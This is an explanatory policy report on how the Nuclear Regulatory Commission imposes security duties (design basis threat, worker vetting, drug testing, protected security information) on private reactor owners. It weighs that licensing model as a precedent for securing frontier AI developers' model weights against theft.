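# Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security Rules for Private Reactor Owners as a Precedent for AI Developers

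## What are the NRC's security rules, and why compare AI developers with reactor owners?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States and regulates their safety and security. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), the agency must provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" and promote the common defense and security. Adequate protection is the level of safety and security that the NRC must require of every reactor owner.

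Most of those owners are private companies, and the demands on them are unusual. An owner has to keep a guard force that can beat a team of armed attackers, investigate the people it lets into the plant, and test them for drugs and alcohol. These rules apply to an owner whether or not it takes government contracts, which is why they interest people who want better security at the companies building the most capable AI models.

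### Reactors, owners and licenses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved atomic energy for the federal government, under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let companies build and run reactors. The commission then had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating it, so in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the new NRC. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, count 94 commercial power reactors under the NRC, plus 29 reactors for research and testing. Utilities and electricity generators, many of them with shareholders, own most of the 94. A few belong to public bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that also needs an NRC license.

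The Atomic Energy Act bars any "person" from running a reactor without a license, and it defines "person" to include companies, universities and most public bodies. Reactors of the Department of Energy and its contractors are exempt, as are military reactors when the president directs it. A commercial license lasts up to 40 years, and a renewal adds up to 20. The company that holds the license, called the licensee, must follow the NRC's regulations throughout. If it doesn't, the agency can modify, suspend or revoke the license, and the plant can't earn revenue without one.

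### The three duties

A licensee must be able to defeat the design basis threat, an attack whose severity the government sets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), it specifies how many attackers a plant might face, how well trained they would be, and how they would arm themselves and fight. The NRC publishes a general description but withholds the specifics from the public. It assumes the attackers' aim is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's whole physical protection program to protect against such sabotage. To that extent the rule is performance-based, meaning it states the result and leaves the method to the company. The NRC also imposes many detailed requirements, some of which it now wants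 to drop.

Guards and fences do little to stop an employee with a badge, so plants also run an access authorization program. It decides who gets and keeps unescorted access, which is permission to enter a plant's protected areas without supervision. A site has an outer buffer that the owner controls. Inside the buffer is a protected area, open only to some employees and to escorted visitors, and within that is a vital area with further barriers.

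Fitness for duty is the program of drug and alcohol testing and fatigue limits for nuclear workers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), it aims to provide reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy, reliable and not impaired by legal or illegal drugs or any other cause.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In June 2026 the agency proposed changes to physical security, access authorization and fitness for duty, which it expects to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The existing rules, if used as a precedent for AI developers, therefore include some requirements that the regulator itself now considers too heavy.

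### What an AI developer has to guard

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its most sensitive possession is a very large file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, explains why theft of a model's weights matters more than theft of most trade secrets. The weights are the product of expensive data, research and computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which it might be possible to work out from the weights.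 Both models are now old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one makes the weights worth stealing.

A thief also gets away from the developer's controls. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut customers off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines, and it can't call the copy back. By RAND's count in 2024, this had already happened once, or twice on a looser reading: the weights of a model then near the frontier leaked, and nobody could get them back. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once they have, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies.)

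RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are hacking techniques, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired as an ordinary job candidate, and armed break-in. A developer that takes capable thieves seriously therefore has to think about guards and staff vetting, much as a reactor owner does. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that the number of people with authorized access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

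RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give developers and governments a common vocabulary. A system's level depends on which attackers it can probably stop, and each level adds to the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
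| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Central, restricted storage of weights; an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of staff |
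| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level and that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Its experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper half of the scale is therefore informed judgment rather than an engineering standard.

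RAND's scale and the NRC's design basis threat both assume that security can be judged only against a specified attacker. The NRC requires every power reactor licensee to defend against its design basis threat, but RAND's levels are not binding, and RAND deliberately left open which level a given model needs. A later RAND report extends the scale from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

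### A license or a contract

The US government often imposes security requirements on private companies by contract. A company that wants classified defense work joins the National Industrial Security Program. It obtains a facility clearance, which is a government finding that it may handle classified information, and follows detailed rules for handling it. The company can lose the clearance and the work if it breaks the rules. It can also give up the work and keep its other business if it finds the rules too expensive.

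Firms may opt out of the program for cleared contractors, but a nuclear company cannot operate without a license, as *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out in its comparison of seven US security regimes.

The option to turn down defense contracts matters a great deal for AI, because a developer can make its money elsewhere. A company that sells subscriptions to the public and software to businesses could train a very dangerous model without ever bidding for classified work, so security clauses in defense contracts would never apply to it. Mitch and colleagues found the same limit in their own scheme for the government to approve AI developers for federal use. It would reach only developers that choose federal business, and the government couldn't make the terms very strict without driving them away. Under a licensing system, a company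 that dislikes the terms has to leave the industry.

Contract rules also protect government secrets that a company holds, while the reactor rules protect the public from what attackers could do with a company's own plant. Model weights are a company's own property and are not state secrets unless the government classifies them, so the worry about their theft looks more like the reactor problem than the contractor problem.

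The problem is also economic. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $19 billion. The developer has no commercial reason to spend as though it stood to lose $20 billion. Mitch and colleagues say this mismatch is why security is compulsory in the nuclear and chemical industries, where outsiders bear most of the harm from a breach. Developers do have reasons to guard their weights, which would be very valuable to a competitor, and several have published security commitments. The central question is whether those reasons are enough. Mitch and colleagues doubt that they are when the thief is a foreign state and developers are racing one another, because security measures slow work down and a company may expect its rivals to skimp on them.

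Several groups and writers compare AI with nuclear power, though not all for the same purpose. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a regulator with three tiers of license for frontier models above set thresholds of computing power. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for classing frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life science research. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), also hold up the 1954 act as a model. They admire its single, clear federal regime, under which American companies could commercialize a disruptive technology and keep the country ahead of a rival power. Their argument is compatible with light security duties.

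Making security rules a condition of a license doesn't ensure that companies follow them. HIPAA, the 1996 health records law, is compulsory for health care providers, yet when federal auditors began checking a sample of them, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defense contractors, whose duties are set by contract, had similar problems, and a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication. In both cases the government had mostly relied on the companies' own assurances that they complied. Mitch and colleagues, who report both episodes, also found too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security in practice. They expect a compulsory regime to cost the AI industry more than any of the alternatives, which raises concerns about small firms and competition with China.

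### Reactor owners with clearances

The contrast needs one qualification, because some reactor owners hold facility clearances too. The rules are in part 95 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*. They name the NRC as one of four "cognizant security agencies", which supervise the protection of classified information in private hands. The others are the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the CIA. (Part 95 also uses the phrase "access authorization" for an individual's government clearance, a different thing from the vetting program at a plant.)

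A licensee needs one of these clearances only if it needs classified information. The NRC's brochure *NRC Facility Security Clearance Program* (2024) describes the steps. The agency first decides provisionally whether the company has a need to know. It then examines the company's security plan and any foreign ownership or influence, and it clears the senior manager and the officers in charge of security and insider threats. There are two types of clearance, and neither goes higher than Secret. A "possessing" clearance lets the company keep classified material, while a "nonpossessing" clearance lets its people see the material only at an approved location.

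In its *Draft OMB Supporting Statement* for part 95, the NRC estimated that the rules affect about 20 organizations, 16 of them reactor licensees, and that only four possess classified information. It estimated that reporting and recordkeeping take 940 hours a year for all the organizations combined. Several licensees had recently asked to end clearances they held under a voluntary program, but the agency expected the number of cleared organizations to grow again. Its 2026 proposal would also shorten part 95 by replacing duplicate text with references to the general rulebook for cleared contractors.

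A licensee that gives up its clearance loses access to classified information but can keep running its reactor. It must still be able to defeat the design basis threat, and must still vet and drug-test the people who enter the site, because its operating license requires this.

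## What law lets the NRC impose security on a private company?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allows the NRC to require guards, vetting and drug tests as conditions of an operating license. It lets the agency write most of the license terms. Congress has amended the act many times, and some of the most specific security powers date only from 2005.

### The ban and the license

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act bans making, possessing, running, importing or exporting a reactor without a license, so the NRC's control begins before a plant sells any electricity. Without this ban, the NRC could advise owners about security but would have no license to withhold from an owner that ignored the advice.

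Section 103 lets the NRC grant commercial licenses, subject to conditions it sets by rule to carry out the act. Applicants must agree to follow the agency's safety standards and provide any technical information the agency considers necessary for security or public safety. The NRC must refuse any license it thinks would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. With some exceptions, it must also refuse licenses to companies under foreign control. The phrase "common defense and security" recurs throughout the act, and most of the act's security powers depend on it. Congress defined it only as the common defense and security of the United States, which gives the agency wide discretion to interpret it.

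Sections 183 and 187 of the Atomic Energy Act make every license subject to later amendments of the act and to later NRC rules. A company that obtained a 40-year license in 1985 therefore couldn't refuse new security rules in 2009 on the ground that its license was older.

### Rules, orders and inspections

Section 161 gives the NRC the power to impose its requirements. One subsection lets it set standards for holding and using nuclear material, including reactor fuel, that it considers "necessary or desirable" for the common defense and security or for protecting health, life or property. Another lets it regulate how owners design, site and run their plants. That subsection also lets it make rules against theft of material and reserve some work with sensitive quantities for people who have passed an investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty".

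"Desirable" is a low standard, so the NRC can make an owner hire more guards without waiting for an attack or proving that one is likely. But a court can strike down an arbitrary demand. The agency can act by rule, which binds a whole class of licensees after public notice and comment, or by order, which applies to particular licensees and can take effect much sooner.

Section 161 also lets the agency require records and reports, inspect plants and issue subpoenas. License conditions do little if the regulator has to rely on the company's own claims of compliance, as federal agencies mostly did with health care providers and defense contractors. Section 190 removes one reason for an owner to keep quiet about a lapse, because nobody can use a report the NRC requires on an incident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that incident.

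### Criminal records, machine guns and mock attacks

Congress itself had to open federal criminal records to a private employer and set aside state gun laws, because a general power to make rules doesn't allow an agency to do either.

Section 149 requires the NRC to make licensees fingerprint anyone who gets unescorted access to a reactor. The prints go through the NRC to the attorney general for a criminal history check, the company pays, and the NRC can pass the result back to it. Congress added some protection for workers. A company can't make its final decision solely on the basis of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or of an arrest more than a year old whose outcome nobody knows. The worker must also have a chance to correct and explain the record before a final decision goes against them. (The full vetting program goes well beyond fingerprints.)

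Section 161A, which Congress added in 2005, lets the NRC authorize a licensee's guards to carry machine guns, short-barreled rifles and large-capacity magazines, even where federal or state law would otherwise forbid them. Each guard must first undergo a background check. The NRC could not use this power until the attorney general approved guidelines for it. That had not happened when the NRC finished its general security rule, *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), so it left the weapons provisions for a separate rule.

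Two other sections bind the regulator more than the owners. Section 170D requires the NRC to evaluate, at least every three years, whether a plant's private guards can defend it against the design basis threat. The evaluation must include a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack by a trained team. The NRC must make the owner correct any serious weakness and must report the results to two congressional committees every year. The NRC could probably have done most of this under section 161, but section 170D prevents it from quietly stopping. It may still suspend an evaluation that would endanger a plant during a period of heightened threat.

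Section 170E, also from 2005, ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat within 18 months and to consider 12 factors, among them suicide attacks and help from several insiders. In the resulting rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC held that having to consider the factors did not oblige it to include any of them, and it left some out.

### Penalties and hearings

Under section 186 the NRC can revoke a license because of a false statement in the application or a breach of the act, the regulations or the license itself. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, it can enter a plant and run it before going through the usual procedures, as long as it pays compensation. Section 188 lets it take over a plant after revoking the license, if the public still needs the electricity. These takeover powers address a problem with licensing, since the regulator may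 want to punish a company whose plant has to keep running.

Revocation is drastic, so the act also provides smaller penalties. The table lists the amounts stated in the act, but inflation adjustments raise the civil penalty, and general federal sentencing law also affects the criminal fines.

| Section | Conduct | Maximum penalty in the act |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | Willfully having or running a reactor without a license | $10,000 and 10 years in prison; up to life if the aim is to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
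| 223 | Willfully breaking a security rule or order issued under the main parts of section 161 | $5,000 and two years; $20,000 and 20 years with the same hostile aim |
| 234 | Breaking a license condition or licensing rule, willfully or not | Civil penalty of $100,000 per violation, for each day it continues |
| 236 | Knowingly damaging a licensed reactor or its fuel, or shutting it down by tampering | $10,000 and 20 years; up to life if somebody dies |

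The NRC can impose the civil penalty in section 234 without a prosecutor, while the attorney general handles criminal cases. The NRC can impose this penalty for careless mistakes and can reduce or cancel it. Section 236, unlike the others, targets saboteurs, whether or not they have any connection with the owner. It also covers plants under construction if the damage could endanger the public once the plant is running.

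Owners can challenge the NRC's decisions. Section 189 gives a hearing, on request, to anyone whose interests might be affected by a licensing decision or a rule about licensees' activities. Final decisions can then be challenged in a federal appeals court. Neighbors and campaign groups have the same right, and they have argued in court that the NRC requires too little of owners.

### From the statute to the gate

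The guard who stops a delivery truck outside a nuclear plant works for the owner or a security contractor, but the guard's instructions are ultimately based on the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 161 of the act, the NRC issued one rule that describes the threat, which includes a bomb in a land vehicle, and another that requires each owner to protect its plant against that threat. The owner then writes a physical security plan for its site, along with plans for training its guards and responding to an attack. Among other things, it must work out how far from the reactor to stop vehicles for a check.

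The NRC reviews and approves the owner's security plan, which then becomes a condition of the license. If the plan requires guards to check trucks at a gate and they stop doing so, the owner has violated its license, even if no regulation mentions that gate. The NRC can then impose a penalty for each day of the violation.

The arrangement requires the owner to do the detailed work, which is sensible because the owner knows the site. It also makes the owner's promises legally binding. A voluntary security commitment by an AI company might contain the same words as one of these plans, but no regulator would have approved it, and the company could rewrite it at any time.

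### Adequate protection and cost

How much security the NRC can demand depends on Section 182, which requires an applicant to supply enough information for the agency to find that the plant will be compatible with the common defense and security and will give the public's health and safety "adequate protection". Congress didn't define "adequate". The NRC often uses the phrase "no undue risk" for the same standard.

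The leading interpretation came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged a rule on when the NRC could demand changes to existing plants, arguing that the agency could never consider cost in making those demands. The court disagreed, but it threw out the rule anyway because it allowed the NRC to consider cost at the wrong point.

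According to the court, the act has two tiers. The lower tier, section 182, obliges the NRC to decide what adequate protection requires and to impose it on every licensee, without considering cost in either step. The upper tier, section 161, allows but doesn't oblige the agency to demand more than adequate protection. When it does so, it may consider cost and even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

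Suppose a new barrier would cost $50 million per plant. If the NRC decides that plants without the barrier are not adequately protected, every owner has to build it, even one that would rather close than pay. If the plants are already adequately protected, the NRC can consider whether the added safety is worth $50 million.

The judges' main reason was that section 182 gives a plain command about health and safety and doesn't mention cost. They admitted that this didn't settle the matter, because "adequate" implies some discretion and one could reasonably argue that it extends to cost. So they also relied on the act's purposes and history, an old Supreme Court decision about reactor licensing, and the NRC's earlier reading of the standard.

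The ruling forbids the NRC to consider cost when setting the level of adequate protection, but it doesn't define that level, and the court accepted that adequate protection is not absolute protection. A commission worried about the industry's costs could therefore choose a modest level without mentioning them. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that cost had influenced the choice, especially in security, where the agency keeps much of its reasoning secret.

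The case concerned safety improvements, but the NRC applies the same standard to security. Its 2007 rule on the design basis threat explicitly redefined the level of security needed for adequate protection, so the NRC could require protection against the new threat regardless of cost. The standard can also justify requiring less. Some reactors may use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and would normally be subject to much stricter rules against theft. In 2009 the NRC decided that adequate protection didn't require all of those rules, because the fuel assemblies' size and weight make them hard to steal.

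The adequate-protection standard also limits what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do in 2026. On the court's reading, the agency can't use the savings it expects from its proposed changes to justify dropping a measure needed for adequate protection. It must find that plants will still be adequately protected without the measure, and it maintains that they will be.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires in the design, equipment or operating procedures of a plant it has already licensed. Sections 183 and 187 expose owners to new demands for the whole life of a license, so owners have wanted some limit on the agency's power to impose them.

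The NRC's first backfit rule, in 1970, allowed a backfit if it would provide "substantial, additional protection" that public safety or national security required. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant complained that the rule had not made the agency look systematically at whether older plants needed improvement. But in a 1985 report, the chairman of the NRC's regulatory reform task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have made plants less safe. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, described how such backfits could happen. Separate units of the NRC's staff raised concerns that utilities felt they had to satisfy to get approval, and the agency did no detailed analysis of costs and benefits in those cases.

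In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule, which required a backfit to increase protection substantially and the increase to justify the cost. The staff had to write an analysis that considered nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, and the cost of keeping the plant shut down during the work. The rule exempted backfits needed to bring a plant into compliance or to prevent undue risk.

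In the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC said that the exemption did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk. The agency could therefore ignore cost when it enforced its existing standard of adequate protection, but would have to consider cost whenever it thought about raising that standard. The D.C. Circuit threw out the rule in 1987 because of this requirement to consider cost.

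The agency tried again in 1988 with an amended rule. As the NRC describes it, the agency does not consider cost when it is ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, or when it is making an owner comply with existing requirements and written commitments. Any other backfit has to pass the cost test. The same court upheld the amended rule in a second *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

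The rule protects owners because the NRC can't require improvements without showing that they are worth the money. It also gives the agency a reason to classify a security demand as part of adequate protection, which exempts the demand from the cost-benefit test. Nobody has good figures for the yearly chance of an armed attack on a reactor, so a security measure might fail the test simply for lack of data. The same problem would arise with the theft of model weights by a foreign state.

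### The orders of 2002 and 2003

The NRC responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by issuing orders. Its security rules for power reactors were already old, and by its own account it had not revised them significantly for nearly 30 years when it proposed new ones in 2006.

The NRC issued the first order on February 25, 2002, five and a half months after the September 11 attacks, and it imposed what the agency called interim compensatory measures. A second order, on January 7, 2003, tightened the vetting of workers. On April 29, 2003, the NRC issued two more, one on guard training and one that made the design basis threat more severe. Owners had to rewrite their security plans to match, and the agency finished reviewing and approving the new plans on October 29, 2004.

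The details are secret, but the NRC says the results include more patrols, larger guard forces, additional posts and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the plant, closer coordination with the police, and more thorough background investigations.

General rules came much later than the orders. The NRC proposed a rule on the design basis threat in November 2005, three months after Congress had ordered it to, and published the final version in March 2007. It proposed a wider security rule in October 2006, completed it in March 2009, and gave existing plants until March 31, 2010 to comply, more than eight years after the first order. This gap somewhat overstates how much slower rulemaking is than issuing orders, because the agency had no great reason to hurry while the orders were in force. Even so, the wider rule took almost two and a half years to get from proposal to final text.

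The public's right to comment caused part of the delay. The threat rule drew 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. Several commenters argued that the agency had put off its real decision on attacks from the air until the final version, so that nobody could respond to it, and that it should withdraw the rule and start again. The NRC rejected the argument because its proposal had listed all 12 of Congress's factors and asked for comments on them. The process for the 2003 threat order was faster but had fewer participants. The agency consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, whose companies would bear the cost.

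The NRC had told the companies from the start that it intended to replace the orders with rules. An order binds only the licensees that receive it, so a rule was needed to cover every company that applied for a license later. The delay also let the agency learn from reviewing the new plans, inspecting plants and watching mock attacks. The 2009 rule included several requirements that had not come directly from the orders. For example, each plant's two alarm stations must now have equivalent capabilities, so that a single act by attackers can't disable the key functions of both.

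Cybersecurity requirements went through the whole sequence. The February 2002 order contained some, and the 2009 rule expanded them considerably. Each existing licensee then had 180 days after the rule took effect to submit a cybersecurity plan as an amendment to its license. The agency put these requirements in their own section so that it could later extend them to other kinds of facilities.

In the autumn of 2001, an agency without the power to issue orders could only have asked owners to act voluntarily, or started a rulemaking and waited. AI capabilities and thieves' methods change much faster than reactors do, so an AI regulator that could act only by rule would often be enforcing requirements written for an earlier generation of models.

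### Safeguards Information

A security plan is not much use if everybody can read it, but classifying it is awkward because hundreds of people at a plant may need to know parts of it, and each would need a government clearance. In section 147, Congress created a separate category called Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but still protected by law. It covers the details of how a company guards nuclear material and the location of certain equipment vital to safety.

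Section 147 lets the NRC prohibit, by rule or order, disclosures that could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The prohibition applies to anyone, licensed or not, so it can cover a former employee or a consultant. Violations carry civil penalties under section 234, and willful violations are crimes under section 223. The agency can also refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for the information. Access to it requires a fingerprint check, as unescorted access to a plant does, but this check is much less extensive than a security clearance investigation.

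Congress was wary of giving a regulator this much control over speech, so it added limits. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed. It can't use the act to conceal the routes and quantities of certain shipments, including those of spent fuel, and it can't withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Courts can review its decisions about what counts as Safeguards Information. The agency must also report to Congress every quarter on what it has protected and why.

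The Safeguards Information category lets the NRC publish a rule while withholding the sensitive details. For the design basis threat, details such as weapons and ammunition are in separate documents that contain classified information or Safeguards Information. The agency can update those documents after a periodic threat review without a new rulemaking, as long as the changes stay within the wording of the public rule. This is quick and keeps useful information from attackers, but members of the public who read the rule can't tell how strong an attack a nearby plant could withstand.

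A similar category could cover AI developers without requiring the government to classify anyone's model. It could protect a description of how a company stores its weights, who can access them and what the alarms detect. It would not keep the weights themselves secret, since section 147 protects information about defenses and has little to do with the value of what they guard.

As part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's move toward performance-based rules, the June 2026 proposal would also let people with access to Safeguards Information view it on networked computers. This would make daily work easier for security staff, but the secrecy of a plant's defenses would depend more on the security of its computer network.

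## What attack must a reactor owner be able to defeat, and who decides?

A reactor owner must be able to defeat an attack called the design basis threat. Its public description, in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is fewer than 300 words long. The five commissioners who head the NRC decide what it contains, and they aim to describe the largest attack that "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against. Stopping anything larger is mainly the government's job. Most disputes over the design basis threat have been about what is reasonable to expect of a private company.

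### The attack in the public rule

The main element is a violent ground assault, which may involve stealth, deception and diversions. The attackers could come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, as a mix of groups and individuals, or as individuals entering separately. The plant must be ready for all of these. When the NRC adopted this wording in 2007, it explained that a defense that could handle only a single group, or only several small ones, would break the rule.

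The attackers are dedicated, have military skills and are willing "to kill or be killed". They know which equipment or locations they have to reach. They carry explosives, silenced automatic weapons that are accurate at long range, and chemicals that could incapacitate the guards, so armed responders must have gas masks. They may use land vehicles or boats to get themselves and their equipment close to the vital areas.

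The attackers also have inside help. A passive insider supplies information, while an active one might open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting. In 2007 the NRC deleted the word "individual" from the insider provision so that it could cover more than one insider. Police officers and National Guard members posted at a plant don't count as insiders, because they don't work for the owner and the NRC doesn't regulate them. The NRC would treat an attacker who had infiltrated one of those forces as part of the outside attack.

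The rule then lists an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyberattack. Either bomb may be timed to coincide with the ground assault. The rule describes the cyberattack only as "a cyber attack", without specifying the attacker's skill or resources. A public rule for AI developers would need much more detail here, since a hacker could steal model weights without entering the building.

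According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a reactor owner must stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The owner can meet this duty even if every attacker escapes. When the commissioners revised the threat in 2003, they agreed that owners don't have to defeat attackers in the military sense, because that might require offensive tactics that private guards can't legally use.

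The owner must currently provide "high assurance" of this protection. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed changing the phrase to "reasonable assurance", the term it uses for safety. It maintains that the two are functionally equivalent. The commissioners took the same position in 2016, when they also warned against applying security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. If the phrases are equivalent, the change should make little difference to what a plant has to withstand.

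### Numbers the public can't see

The number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons are in the protected documents that accompany the public rule.

During the 2007 rulemaking, some members of the public complained that this amounted to making rules in secret. The industry had a similar complaint and wanted the NRC to make the protected documents formally part of the rule, so that the agency couldn't change the details without giving companies a say. The NRC rejected both arguments, maintaining that the public text contained every legal requirement and that the protected documents were only unenforceable guidance. It had shown drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, all of which had clearance and a need to know.

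The guidance matters a great deal in practice because, as GAO noted, the mock attackers who test a plant use the number of people, the weapons and the amount of explosives in the detailed threat. An owner that prepared for half as many attackers might be able to argue that it had met the public wording, but it would probably fail the test.

Some commenters wanted reactor owners to be able to defeat at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001, and others wanted up to two dozen. The NRC wouldn't reveal the number it chose. It noted that one official report had counted the hijackings as four separate but coordinated events, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. The NRC said it had considered both views in a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks. GAO, which saw the figure, reported only that it fell within the range of most known terrorist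 cells.

### Sabotage and theft

Section 73.1 contains a second design basis threat, for the theft or diversion of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. It applies mainly to fuel plants that hold large quantities of such material. Power reactors need to protect only against radiological sabotage. Their spent fuel is bulky, hot and so radioactive that the NRC calls most of it "self-protecting", and their fresh fuel normally can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

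The public wording of the two threats is almost identical, but the protected guidance differs, and GAO reported that the NRC sets the tougher standard for plants with weapons-usable material. One reason is that enough stolen material for a bomb could do far more harm than a damaged reactor. The other is that a serious theft attempt would take a more capable team, because thieves have to get out again and saboteurs who are willing to die do not.

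AI developers are more like the fuel plants in one respect, because the main worry is theft of the model weights. But a thief who copies the weights over a network doesn't have to carry anything past guards.

The NRC also exempts research and test reactors from defending against either threat, even if they hold highly enriched uranium. It calls this a policy decision and justifies the lighter rules on the grounds that most of these sites hold small amounts of material and that the material is hard to disperse. A regulator can therefore apply a design basis threat to the most dangerous facilities in an industry and leave the rest under simpler rules.

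### How the threat grew

The first threat rule, in 1977, covered people with hand-held weapons and possibly some inside information. The NRC promised to review the threat as conditions changed, and in 1994 it added a four-wheel-drive vehicle that could carry attackers or a bomb. An intruder had recently driven into a nuclear plant, and terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center with a truck in 1993.

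According to Judge Hall in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the NRC justified the 1994 change by saying that plants were already adequately protected and that the vehicle threat was a "matter of prudence", so it had to weigh the costs against the benefits. In 2007, the NRC instead made the new threat part of adequate protection. It has therefore used both tiers of its authority to raise the threat that plants must defend against.

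The April 2003 order required owners to defend against more attackers, who would be better armed, and a larger vehicle bomb. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued because the NRC had made the change without a public rulemaking. The case became moot when the agency agreed to hold one. Congress set out its 12 factors in August 2005, before the NRC had published its proposed rule.

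The final rule of 2007 included several of them: attacks by multiple groups, suicide attacks, help from insiders, attackers who know how the plant works, attacks by water, and hacking. The NRC had assumed from the start that attackers would be willing to die, but it now stated this in the public text. It also dropped the words "four-wheel drive", so owners had to consider other vehicles too.

The NRC dealt with some of the other factors elsewhere. It covered fires in its orders on limiting damage because, it said, they are a result of an attack and not a characteristic of an attacker. It had already issued an order on shipments of spent fuel, and it treated emergency planning as a separate subject. It also stressed that the threat was never meant to be a worst case, since there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. The NRC looks for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed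 or trained for.

### From intelligence reports to a vote

The NRC's threat analysts rely on intelligence from other agencies because the NRC doesn't gather its own. They report to the commissioners twice a year and recommend changes. GAO described the method they used for the 2003 revision, which they had begun developing in 1999.

The analysts first removed any weapon or tactic that was already in the design basis threat, or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each one that remained, they asked who had used it, where, how often and against what sort of target. A weapon that terrorists had used against a guarded building in a stable country counted for more than one used only in civil wars. The analysts also considered how easily people could buy each weapon.

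The analysts still had to use a lot of judgment, because there had been few attacks on anything like a nuclear plant. They considered a larger number of attackers but decided a bigger group would be more likely to get caught before it could act. For the vehicle bomb, they looked at past attacks such as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which had the force of 4,800 pounds of TNT. They chose a boat bomb big enough to wreck a plant's water intake, since a larger one would do little more damage. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information contradicting the NRC's conclusions, but stressed how little anyone knew about the threat to nuclear plants.

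In January 2003 the staff sent a draft description of the threat to the industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. The staff asked the companies what a private guard force could reasonably handle, what the defenses would cost and how long they would take to build. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to several elements, and three months later the commissioners approved a version that was milder in some respects.

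| Element | The industry's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that big was unlikely, the police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Staff cut it to the size the industry proposed; commissioners agreed |
| Weapons | One would make existing bulletproof shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Staff dropped several; commissioners removed two more |
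| Insider who joins the violence | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept it; commissioners kept it but allowed owners to reduce the risk through vetting and monitoring |

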